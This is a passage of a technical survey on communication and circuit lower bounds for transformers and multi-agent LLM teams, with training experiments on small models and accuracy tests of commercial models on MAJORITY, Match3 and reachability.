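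Their proof turns the vote into a circuit. With order log N tokens from a vocabulary whose size is a power of N, an agent has at most $N^{C\log N}$ possible chains of thought, for some constant C. For each of them, a circuit with a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates can check whether the agent would write exactly that chain. Copies of this circuit test all the chains in parallel, and an OR gate picks out the answer from the copy that matches. A single majority gate on top then counts the votes. According to a 1991 theorem by Aspnes, Beigel and others, such a circuit with ℓ layers must have a size exponential in $N^{1/(4\ell)}$ to compute parity. This gives

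$$\log w + C(\log N)^2 \;\ge\; \text{order } N^{1/(4\ell)}$$

The second term on the left grows more slowly than any power of N, so log w has to supply the rest.

A counting argument also shows why shallow circuits need many voters to compute parity by majority vote. If the majority of an odd number w of voters is right on every input, right votes outnumber wrong ones by at least one each time, so some voter must be right on at least a fraction 1/2 + 1/(2w) of all inputs. Shallow circuits of moderate size can beat random guessing on parity only by an exponentially small margin, so w must be exponentially large.

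The theorem gives no useful number for 1,024 bits. Even with five layers of gates and all constants set to 1, the right side exceeds the (log N)² term only when N is above about 10^101. The theorem also covers only votes that are never wrong, though Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conjecture a similar result for votes with good accuracy. In practice, people use voting to cancel random mistakes, which the agents in this theory don't make.

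### Which limits come from the split and which from the transformer

Some of these bounds are on the number of bits agents send each other, and would hold for agents of any design, even with unlimited computing power. Others hold only because a hard-attention head reads one position at a time.

| Task | Depth | Messages | Size | Basis of the lower bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Constant | Constant | w | Every worker has to look |
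| State tracking | N/w + log w | w | N | Messages: every chunk matters. Depth and size: hard attention |
| k-hop reasoning | k | k | wk is enough | Messages and depth: bits between two agents |

The theorem on voting and the proof that few messages imply a short chain of thought also concern hard attention. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues show that their lower bounds extend to softmax transformers whose precision and vector length stay fixed as the input grows. This extension does not cover the softmax models in the one-layer proofs, where the precision p may grow as log N. With that much precision, a worker can compute its chunk's parity in a single pass, so the N/w term disappears, but the workers still have to send and merge their results.

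The contrast between recall and state tracking thus depends on the agents being a particular kind of transformer. Agents with unlimited computing power would process a chunk in one step for either task, while recurrent networks would have difficulty with recall but might track a state more efficiently. For k-hop reasoning, the lower bound on the number of messages comes from how the facts are divided among the agents, so a better model can't get below it.

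### Dividing a long question in practice

Suppose a company splits several thousand contracts among 50 workers. Finding the contract that names a certain supplier is a recall task, and one round of searching is enough. The workers can count the expired contracts by merging their counts in pairs. The total can exceed any fixed number of states, but it still fits into one token of log N bits. Finding out who insures that supplier's parent company takes one round per hop, and a system that collects a single summary from each worker may never receive the fact it needs, because the workers didn't know it would matter when they wrote their summaries.

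Questions based on set disjointness require more communication. Suppose the company wants to know whether any bank account appears in two workers' piles. With 100,000 possible accounts, two workers who must never be wrong need to exchange 100,000 bits in the worst case, or about 6,400 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Splitting the input is a poor choice here because a small two-layer transformer can compare the lists if both are in its context.

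In all these bounds, agents can send whatever is most useful. Chu and Shen show how much information a bad message format can lose. Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the company delivered. If all combinations are equally likely, each agent correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%, whatever it has observed. Pooling these probabilities gives no information about whether the connectors match, although one agent could settle the question by sending the other a single bit. Chu and Shen define the loss from reporting only probabilities as the extra uncertainty that remains when the team has every agent's exact probability instead of the evidence behind it, which is one bit in this example.

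### Agents that share the input or fetch what they need

The split also has to be fixed and without overlap. If every agent has the whole input, no facts need to pass between them. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) go further, arguing that one agent with the full context can do at least as well as a team that works from messages about it, because the single agent could produce the same messages itself and apply the team's rule to them. Their argument is about information and doesn't limit how much the agent computes. The result on size fills part of this gap by showing that imitating the team takes only about twice as many steps.

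Tran and Kiela add that the argument can fail when a model uses a long context badly, because the agent then works from a degraded copy of the input and a well-organised team may recover more. *PACE* (2026) treats it as an empirical principle that agents with identical prompts, and so the same evidence, can't add information by talking. Even when the evidence is divided, a team gains only if its members disclose what they have and interpret it correctly. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) separates the losses caused by dependence between chunks, the model's own noise and errors in combining the results. Splitting the input can therefore help if it reduces the loss from noise by more than it increases the other two.

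An agent that can fetch documents doesn't need another agent to hold them. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies pointer chasing in a table of n entries outside the model's context. If the agent can open any entry by its address, k hops take k reads, one after another, and the context needs room for only one or two entries at a time. If it has to move through the table one entry at a time, and only reads entries that an earlier one pointed to, it needs at least 3kn/256 moves on average. For ten hops through a million entries, this is at least about 117,000 moves instead of ten reads. Other tools can remove limits altogether. For example, a worker that can run a program can easily compute the parity of its chunk.

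*Message Passing Enables Efficient Reasoning* (Liu, Arora and colleagues, 2026) measures context length instead of counting messages. It considers w workers over T rounds, where each worker needs m-token messages from q others in every round. If a central agent collects and redistributes everything, its context grows to order Twm, while workers that write directly to one another each need only order Tqm. For a 25 × 25 Sudoku with one worker per cell, w is 625 and q is 64, so the central agent's context is about ten times as long. Both Twm and Tqm are upper bounds for particular designs, so they don't prove that a central agent must use that much context.

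A model can also call itself on part of a problem, in a fresh context, and receive only the answer. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, prove that with a context of order S tokens, where S is at least the length of the input, such a model can solve any problem that a computer can solve in time exponential in S. An ordinary chain of thought within the same context can solve only problems that take a computer time of about S². The recursive model works out what the computer's memory contains at one moment by calling itself about the moment before, and each call has to store only the input, a time and a place in memory. The calls may be nested exponentially deep, and the total number of tokens can be larger still. More elaborate control programs around the model do not expand the set of problems it can solve with a context of this size.

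This is consistent with the result on size, because Yang and colleagues limit the context of each call but not the total work. It also doesn't remove the communication needed when the input is split, since every call in their proof can read the whole input. They note that recursion doesn't help a model find a fact in a text too long for its context unless the model has some other way to retrieve the relevant part. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a system that provides one by keeping the prompt outside the model and letting the model inspect it piece by piece. The model can choose each piece based on what it has just found, so the bounds for workers with fixed shares of the input don't apply directly to this system.

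## Experiments on small transformers trained from scratch

Training runs can show how much larger than the proven minimum a model has to be before it learns the task, though they can't refute a correct lower bound. Researchers who train small transformers from scratch control depth, width and data, so they can vary one at a time and look for the point where accuracy drops.

A drop in performance may come from a lack of capacity or from training that misses suitable weights. One check is to compare the number of bits a layer can carry with the number in the whole input. If the layer can carry the entire input, a bound from communication complexity can't explain the failure.

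### Depth and the number of hops

Sanford and colleagues tested their claim that $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers are enough for k hops of repeated induction heads. They trained GPT-2-style decoders with two to six layers, four heads and 128-dimensional vectors. Each input was a sequence of 99 symbols from an alphabet of four. A token at the front gave the number of hops, from 0 to 16, and the model had to answer at every position. Each model trained on 3.2 million fresh sequences, and a laptop was enough for all the runs.

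| Layers | Parameters | Largest k by the formula | Error at that k | Largest k with under 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 413,440 | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 3 | 611,712 | 3 | 4.8% | 3 |
| 4 | 809,984 | 7 | 11% | 5 |
| 5 | 1,008,256 | 15 | 38% | 8 |
| 6 | 1,206,528 | 31 | Not tested | 15 |

Random guessing would give an error of about 75%. With error limited to 5%, the number of hops a model can follow roughly doubles with each added layer, growing from 1 to 15 over four extra layers. The table shows a more gradual transition than the sharp one Sanford and colleagues describe at the depth their formula gives. The formula gives five layers for 8 to 15 hops, but the five-layer model's error rises from 3.7% to 38% over that range. The six-layer model has an error of only 3.5% at 15 hops. Near the top of each range of hops for which the formula gives the same depth, trained models need about one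 layer more than the construction does.

The shallow models failed despite having enough bandwidth. With 16 bits per number, a layer of 128 numbers can carry 2,048 bits to one position, while the whole sequence contains fewer than 200. A model with unlimited per-token networks could therefore collect the entire input at one position and compute the answer there. The conditional lower bound also doesn't apply, because it assumes a width below k. Sanford and colleagues note that they made their vectors longer than the sequences to speed up training, and that this may help shallow models get some answers right. The experiment supports the formula as a description of what models learn in training, but it doesn't test the limit on what their weights can represent.

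Doubling the number of heads and the length of the vectors helped about as much as adding one layer, but required more than three times as many parameters (4.0 million for the wide model with five layers, compared with 1.2 million for the narrow one with six).

The attention patterns suggest that the deeper models learned to combine pointers. In the six-layer model on a 16-hop question, heads in layers two to six pointed 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops away, compared with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 in the construction. The learned pointers grow faster than one hop per layer but don't double at every layer. In the four-layer model, which got 61% of its answers wrong at 16 hops, the later heads didn't match any pointer as clearly.

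The amount of data also affected which method the models learned. Models that trained repeatedly on the same 3,000 sequences did almost as well as those given fresh sequences. With only 1,000 sequences, all the models overfitted, but deeper ones did better on short chains. In that case, the six-layer model followed three hops one at a time in its last three layers, without doubling.

### Lookups and brackets

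Bhattamishra and colleagues compared transformers with recurrent networks on two tasks. Their theory predicts that transformers will do better on one and recurrent networks on the other. They trained each model on up to 16 million fresh examples and tuned its learning rate.

In the first task, the model read a list of 20 to 400 symbols, followed by a position, and had to name the symbol at that position. A one-layer transformer of width 64 reached near-perfect accuracy within a few thousand training steps. The comparison models were five recurrent designs with up to six layers and a width of 256: LSTMs, linear transformers, RetNet and two state-space models, DSS and Mamba. (State-space models are recurrent networks whose updates are simple enough to train in parallel.) All five lost accuracy on lists of more than 100 symbols, and ten times as many training steps didn't help.

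The theory predicts this ranking, but only for much longer inputs, as Bhattamishra and colleagues acknowledge. The alphabet had 64 symbols, so each symbol takes six bits, and a memory of 256 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 682 symbols. Training seems to fail long before the memory is full.

The other task was to check strings of round and square brackets nested at most two deep. A one-layer transformer of width 256 was nearly perfect up to length 100 but less accurate on longer strings. Two-layer transformers, LSTMs and Mamba, all of width only 64, were nearly perfect up to length 400. This is again the predicted ranking, since two layers or a small recurrent memory are enough for the task and one small attention layer is not. But at 16 bits per number, the theorem rules out a layer of width 256 only for strings of more than about 23,000 brackets, which is more than 200 times the length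 at which the trained layer's accuracy began to drop.

### Heads that score three tokens

Kozachinskiy and colleagues trained models with ordinary, triangular, third-order and Strassen attention on function composition, Match3 and their two tasks about relations. Third-order attention had previously existed only in theoretical work. Strassen attention learned all four tasks and was significantly more accurate than ordinary attention on each. It also took less training time and computation than triangular and third-order attention, which also combine three tokens.

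The ranking is consistent with their theorem, which implies that a small ordinary layer must fail on all four tasks once the input is long enough. But the theorem may not explain the ranking, because it probably forces failure only on enormous inputs. On shorter ones, ordinary attention may do worse because suitable weights are hard to find. For function composition, a more useful comparison is with two ordinary layers, which can also represent the task.

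### Learning to search a graph

In these experiments, we can only infer from the results what the models learned. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves what a model learns in a simplified case. The task is depth-first search in a directed graph. Starting from a given vertex, the model moves to an unvisited neighbour if there is one and otherwise backtracks, until it reaches the target. The prompt lists each edge as a start vertex, an end vertex and a separator, and the model writes the search as a chain of thought.

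A single layer needs a width of at least order |E|, the number of edges, even to output the only neighbour of the last vertex in the prompt. The proof reduces INDEX to this task. Alice's bits fill a square grid, and each bit becomes an edge whose start encodes the row and whose end encodes both the column and the bit. Bob replaces the start of the edge whose bit he wants with a new vertex q, and the prompt ends with q. The only edge out of q then leads to a vertex whose name contains the bit. Alice can compute her partial sums because she holds only the ends of edges and knows that the last token is q. As in the proof about induction heads, the initial vector of an edge's end contains no information about the edge's start.

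The grid uses only about $3\sqrt{|E|}$ vertices, so the required width grows as the square of the number of vertices, |V|, in dense graphs. The simple count gives 12,480 bits, so the layer with 12 heads must fail on some graph with 337 vertices and 12,544 edges, which takes a prompt of about 38,000 tokens.

Two layers need a width of only order |V| log |V|. The first layer copies each edge's start into the vector of its end. The second layer has two heads that score the possible next moves. The forward head raises the score of every neighbour of the current vertex and lowers the score of vertices the search has already visited. The backtracking head compares arrivals at the current vertex with departures from it. Completed detours cancel out, leaving a smaller score for the vertex from which the search first arrived. The model therefore goes back only when there is no unvisited neighbour.

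For the learning result, Ma and Sojoudi fix the first layer and the value matrices, and train only the matrices that determine the second layer's attention scores. All the training examples come from one small graph with randomly renamed vertices, in which the search visits several dead ends in turn and returns from each. Because every renaming is equally likely, the training equations reduce to eight numbers. After training for a time t, the scores are roughly

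$$\text{unvisited neighbour: } 2\ln t, \qquad \text{previous vertex: } \ln t, \qquad \text{other vertices: } 0$$

Softmax turns a difference of ln t into odds of about t to 1. It therefore gives an unvisited neighbour more weight than the previous vertex, by a margin that grows with t, and gives the previous vertex more weight than all the others. The trained model can search any directed graph with the same number of vertices, including graphs with cycles that never occurred in training.

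In an experiment with 16 vertices, the learned scores grew almost exactly as predicted, with factors of 1.97 to 2.00 where the prediction was 2, and 0.99 where it was 1. On test positions from 300 random graphs, the model chose correctly in nearly all cases from about t = 40. The exceptions, which took until about t = 20,000, were positions where the current vertex also had an edge back to the previous one, so the previous vertex got points from both heads. Returning to the starting vertex also improved slightly more slowly than other moves, because the training examples never included that move.

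These results show how training can find the right balance between two heads whose other parts already work, but not that it would find the whole two-layer design. The benefit of further depth has also been shown only by construction. A transformer with $L \ge 3$ layers can check before each move whether the target is within $1 + 2^{L-3}$ steps, which is nine steps for six layers. Ma and Sojoudi don't prove that gradient descent finds this construction, and their design uses encoder attention.

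### Rewarding only the final answer

The graph-search model learned from examples that contained every step. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* studies when a model discovers the steps by itself. The prompt lists the edges of two separate chains of equal length in any order and ends with a vertex on one of them. The model writes vertices until it reaches the end of either chain. It gets a reward of 1 if that end is on the same chain as the given vertex, and 0 otherwise. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, a constant number of steps is not enough to solve this task.

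A single layer can follow a chain by writing out every vertex on the way. The current vertex attends to the edge that starts there, and the value matrix maps that edge to the vertex where it ends. This does not contradict the one-layer bound of Ma and Sojoudi, because each edge here is a single token whose initial vector contains both ends. This approach requires a large vocabulary. With two chains of ten vertices, the prompt has only 19 tokens, but each vector has 420 numbers, one for each of the 20 vertices and 400 possible edges.

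The reward doesn't favour the direct route, because a model that mostly steps backwards, sometimes steps forwards and almost never changes chains also ends up in the right place after a very long walk. The paper proves that training still finds the direct route in polynomial time if enough of the examples start near the end of a chain. The trained model can also handle starting points farther from the end than those in its training data. If the share of examples that start near the end vanishes as the chains get longer, the model's outputs hardly change even after exponentially long training.

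Roughly, this is because in an easy example, where the start is one step from the end, a single forward step earns the reward, and training strengthens the attention from a vertex to its outgoing edge. The layer applies the same rule at every vertex, so what it learns near the end also works at the beginning. An untrained model that starts far from the end will probably wander and change chains many times before it reaches an end, so whether it gets the reward depends very little on any particular step.

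The proof covers one layer of linear attention that can write only vertices. The paper also reports that its findings carry over to experiments with synthetic data and with Qwen language models on mathematical problems. The theory implies that a failure to learn long chains may be due to the choice of examples, even when a single layer has enough capacity.

### Which predicted thresholds have appeared

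Theory and training have matched most closely so far on depth, which grows with the logarithm of the number of hops. Training also showed the advantage of two layers over one in the bracket task. Neither experiment reached the point where a layer has too few bits for the task, and the recurrent networks failed at lookup even though it required only a fraction of their memory. Parity is a more extreme case, since one softmax layer can represent it but small transformers failed to learn it.

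Observing the bit limit would take much narrower layers or much longer inputs. For strings of 400 brackets and 16-bit numbers, the theorem rules out a one-layer model only if all its heads together output fewer than six numbers. Above that size, the proofs don't settle whether a one-layer model can succeed, and the trained layer of width 256 shows that training may not find a solution even in a much wider layer.

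## Tests on large language models

Commercial language models are harder to experiment on than small transformers trained from scratch, because outsiders can't vary their depth, width or training data. Outsiders can change only the prompt, the size of the problem and how much the model writes before it answers. Studies of this kind have used anywhere from six hand-picked puzzles to 9,000 generated problems per model.

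### Six puzzles from January 2024

Peng and colleagues suspected that the limit they had proved for one layer also affects whole models. To illustrate this, they gave six short puzzles to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard before 21 January 2024. Two puzzles were about directions, two about ages and two about families. In one age puzzle, Jan's birthday is a year after Nancy's, Nancy is seven years older than John, and the question is how far apart Jan and John are in age. GPT-4 and Bard answered eight years instead of six. In one family puzzle, Aig is the son of Bef and Caf is the son of Aig. All three models answered that Aig has grandchildren, although the prompt doesn't give enough information to tell. The models were free to reason step by step, but only one of the 18 printed answers is right.

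Peng and colleagues describe the answers as typical, but don't report how many puzzles they tried or how often each model failed. Each puzzle contains only two or three facts, so even a narrow layer could hold all the information in the prompt. The mistakes also don't look like failed lookups. The answer of eight years comes from adding one to seven instead of subtracting it, and in two of the puzzles the model had to notice that a fact was missing. The puzzles show how chatbots reasoned in early 2024, but they have little to do with the theorem.

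### Easy and hard problems in a single pass

In 2025, Schnabel and colleagues tested more systematically whether the BAPO model predicts which problems language models fail on. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a smaller model from each family. The models had to answer without writing any reasoning, since a basic BAPO also produces its answer in one step. The inputs had about 6, 50, 100 or 200 items, with 100 random instances of each problem at each size. Most problems had yes-or-no answers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy, with a margin of error of about ten points.

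The test instances were designed to exclude obvious shortcuts. In MAJORITY, one symbol appears just one more time than the other. In the equality test, unequal lists differ by a swap of two entries, so they contain the same number of 1s. In reachability, the graph consists of two separate paths, and the two queried nodes lie on the same path or on different ones.

Most models stayed accurate at every size on three BAPO-easy problems: looking up an entry in a list, comparing two lists, and Match2. They did worst on Match2. On the BAPO-hard problems MAJORITY, Match3 and reachability, accuracy was low from the start or fell quickly, and at 200 items no model did better than guessing. The larger model in a family generally did better than the smaller one, but its accuracy fell too.

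The BAPO classification was less accurate for some of the additional problems. Set disjointness is BAPO-easy, but the models did poorly on it when each set was a string of 0s and 1s. Schnabel and colleagues attribute this to poor tracking of positions, since the model has to compare the same position in two strings. They added a version that avoids this difficulty by listing the members of each set as numbers. The lookup prompt already avoided it by printing each entry's index next to its value, so the models could search for the index instead of counting. Two other problems become BAPO-hard as the vocabulary grows: finding the only number that occurs once, and finding a number that is in one set but not in another. Accuracy seemed to fall less on these, and a chain of thought made little difference. Schnabel and colleagues suggest that lengthening the list is a poor substitute for enlarging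 the vocabulary.

The tests also included more realistic tasks. One used one-star and five-star hotel reviews whose sentiment another language model had confirmed. The models were much better at finding the one negative review in a positive collection than at deciding whether most reviews were positive. Another task used short Python programs with two chains of assignments, such as "x3 = x0", and asked whether a given variable ends up with the value "a". This is a form of reachability, and accuracy was again much lower than in the search for the negative review. The review results help to answer the objection that language models fail on lists of random bits only because they have rarely read any. But the majority task also requires judging every review, whereas the search only requires one review to stand out.

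When the models could write up to about 250 words before answering, they improved modestly on the smaller hard instances. Two reasoning models without this limit did far better. OpenAI's o3 performed extremely well on all three hard problems, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did almost as well. They often wrote thousands of tokens per question, and sometimes more than 10,000. However, the extra length may not explain all of the difference, because o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are also different models, which their developers presumably trained to use long chains of thought.

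### One model with and without reasoning

Tomlinson and colleagues removed this difficulty by testing the same model with and without reasoning. They used a December 2025 version of GPT-5.2, whose reasoning effort users can set to none, low, medium or high. They also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, which always has a reasoning budget of at least 128 tokens. They left out Anthropic's Claude models because users could not switch off their reasoning or see how many tokens it used. The problems were again MAJORITY, Match3 and reachability, at sizes 5, 11, 25, 51, 75 and 101. With 250 yes instances and 250 no instances at each size, the margin of error is about four percentage points.

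On all three problems, GPT-5.2's accuracy without reasoning and Gemini's on the minimum budget fell quickly to the level of guessing. At every other effort level, GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. So a model that fails in a single pass can succeed with the same weights if it is allowed to write intermediate steps.

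Gemini 2.5 Pro also improved with reasoning but used far more tokens. At size 101, it wrote 8,000 to 9,000 tokens for both MAJORITY and Match3, or 80 to 90 per item. The BAPO construction for Match3 writes only two tokens per number, or about 200 at that size. Gemini's accuracy on MAJORITY still fell to about 75% at the larger sizes, and its accuracy on Match3 began to fall too. Its token use for Match3 and reachability seems to grow more slowly than the input, which doesn't contradict the linear lower bound because Gemini started from such a high token count.

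The linear growth of GPT-5.2's reasoning fits the theory, but the model may have learned to count item by item, the obvious method, whether or not it needs to. A lower bound applies to the shortest chain of thought that works, which may be shorter than the one the model produces.

Three easier problems provide a partial check. When GPT-5.2 had to find the largest number in a list or compare two strings of bits, its token use levelled off as the inputs grew, and the model could achieve near-perfect accuracy without reasoning. Finding the largest number lends itself to an item-by-item scan as much as counting does, so a habit of scanning lists can't fully explain why token use grows on the hard problems. On the third problem, finding the rightmost even number, token use kept rising but stayed far below that of the hard problems. Tomlinson and colleagues suggest that the model was making up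 for poor information about positions. GPT-5.2 therefore seems to write more when a problem is harder for it, but its token use doesn't show why the problem is hard.

### Limiting the number of words

Forcing the chain of thought to be short is a better test of a lower bound. Tomlinson and colleagues switched off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and asked it to reason in its visible answer. In some prompts they asked it to think step by step, in some they specified exactly 50, 100 or 200 words, and in some they described an algorithm to follow.

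| How GPT-5.2 answered | Match3 and reachability | MAJORITY |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Falls to guessing | Falls to guessing |
| After internal reasoning | Near perfect | Near perfect |
| In 50 or 100 visible words | Better than at once, but worse on larger inputs | Poor |
| In 200 visible words | Near perfect even at size 101 | Poor |
| In visible steps without a word limit | High | Poor |

Tomlinson and colleagues conclude that 50 or 100 words are too few for Match3 and reachability. They take the model's success with 200 words as a sign that its internal reasoning is wasteful.

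The bound concerns the worst case, but the test instances may be easier. For a yes instance of Match3 at size 101, the generator plants one matching pair and fills the rest of the list with random numbers from 0 to 202. About 39% of the numbers have a partner by chance. A model that checked ten of them and answered "no" if it found no match would be wrong on about 1% of the yes instances and always right on the no instances. In two of the printed chains for size 25, GPT-5.2 found a match at the first and sixth numbers it checked, respectively. For yes instances of reachability, the generator lays down a path through half of the nodes and then adds random edges, so the shortest route is usually much shorter than that path. Two printed examples have routes of one and two edges.

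A fixed budget of 200 words could therefore be enough for input sizes where a worst-case instance would need more. A stricter test would use lists with at most one matching pair, and inputs long enough that 200 words would also fail.

GPT-5.2 failed on MAJORITY for a different reason. It often stated a total without counting, even when the prompt told it to count one bit at a time. Sometimes it wrote that it couldn't provide the step-by-step count, then gave a total anyway. In one printed example, it did write a running count after each of 25 bits and got the right answer. Tomlinson and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained or instructed the model not to disclose its internal reasoning. The model is nearly perfect at MAJORITY when its reasoning is hidden, so its low accuracy with visible reasoning is not evidence of a limit on what it can compute.

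### Teams of Llama models

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested their multi-agent protocols on real language models, mainly Llama 3.3 70B. A fixed program split the input and passed messages between the agents. For comparison, eight copies of the model each received the whole input, and their most common answer was used. Using 16 copies didn't help significantly. They ran every experiment 100 times.

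The recall test hid one fact in a long document. Voting became less accurate as the document grew and also had some trouble with facts at the very beginning or end. Splitting the document among workers kept accuracy steady. This is a practical advantage for teams, but the theory doesn't predict the drop in voting accuracy, since a single transformer should be able to look up one item in an input of any length.

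The parity tests used strings of 16 to 512 bits. The team that merged results in groups of four was the most accurate, especially on long strings. Accuracy fell less for a team in which all workers reported to one manager than it did for voting. The groups-of-four protocol takes 85 calls on a 256-bit string, and for the final answer to be right 90% of the time, each call can be wrong only about 0.13% of the time. Each call handled only four bits, and Llama was evidently reliable enough at this for the protocol to beat the alternatives.

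This experiment doesn't test the theorem about voting, which covers only voters who write a few tokens each. The prompt told each voter to write a running count for every bit, and a voter that did so without mistakes would get the right answer alone. The voters therefore failed because they made mistakes in following the procedure, and the theory doesn't cover such mistakes.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also found the predicted trade-off between communication and elapsed time, with elapsed time measured in tokens. Much of this agreement followed from the program's design, which fixed the number of rounds and messages in advance. With many small calls, Llama worsened the fit by repeating the question and explaining the procedure, so more communication eventually made the process slightly slower.

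In the k-hop test, the prompt contained facts such as "Paula is the boss of Mary" and asked questions such as who the boss of somebody's friend is. The protocol that looks up one fact per round generally beat voting, and its lead grew with the number of hops. With four hops, the fewest tested, voting sometimes won. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that the risk of failing in at least one round outweighed the difficulty of searching a longer text. If each round succeeds 97% of the time, all four succeed only 89% of the time, and a model that reads everything at once may do better.

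All of these tests put the facts in the prompt, as the theorems require. The theorems do not cover questions that a model has to answer from facts in its weights, so results on those questions would not be evidence either way.

### Whether limited bandwidth explains the failures

The failures occur on inputs far smaller than those to which the theorems about transformers apply. The largest graph in the tests by Tomlinson and colleagues has 101 nodes and 303 edges and takes about 4,000 bits to describe. The longest Match3 list in the tests by Schnabel and colleagues takes about 2,000 bits. A single layer with 32 heads can carry 65,536 bits to one position, so the one-layer bounds don't rule out a perfect score on either. The unconditional bound for several layers applies only to prompts too long to exist. Bounds that rest on conjectures about circuits don't specify a size.

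The tests can support the hypothesis that trained language models use only a small part of their bandwidth. Schnabel and colleagues proposed this hypothesis partly because of their own results, so those results only weakly confirm it. The tests of GPT-5.2 are better evidence because they checked the prediction on a later model.

But other explanations predict many of the same failures. On a list of 200 numbers, Match3 involves nearly 20,000 pairs and Match2 only 200 candidates, so the harder problem also requires more computation. The representation of the input also matters, since a tokeniser may split a number such as −490 into several tokens. Schnabel and colleagues think that models have trouble with Match2 because they handle whole numbers imperfectly. Tokenisation is a less likely cause for the bit strings, since the prompts put a comma between the bits. Errors about positions probably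 explain the poor results on disjointness.

The limit may also come from what models learn in training rather than from the transformer's design. In support of this, Altabaa and colleagues found that small transformers trained on MAJORITY do learn it. Schnabel and colleagues suggest that a small effective bandwidth may even help models generalise when they predict ordinary text.

Another problem with the MAJORITY tests is that both groups, to make the instances difficult, used strings in which the numbers of 0s and 1s differ by exactly one. A 101-bit string in the tests by Tomlinson and colleagues therefore contains either 50 or 51 ones. The right answer is "yes" exactly when the number of 1s is odd, so a BAPO can solve every such string with one summary bit. The prompt doesn't mention this pattern, so a model would presumably try to count, which takes more bits. Even so, the strings lack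 the wide variation in the number of 1s that makes MAJORITY BAPO-hard.

The strings may instead be difficult because the answer is sensitive to small changes in them. In a string with 51 ones, changing any 1 to a 0 reverses the answer. Hahn and Rofin's work implies that transformers rarely learn such sensitive functions on long inputs, regardless of how many bits have to cross a cut.

Parity could help separate the two explanations because it is BAPO-easy but as sensitive as a function can be. If limited bandwidth causes the failures, a language model that answers immediately should do much better on parity than on MAJORITY, whereas if sensitivity causes them, it should do just as badly. Neither Schnabel and colleagues nor Tomlinson and colleagues tested parity. This comparison would be worth running on current models, because companies have released several generations since GPT-5.2 and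 the sizes at which accuracy falls may have changed.
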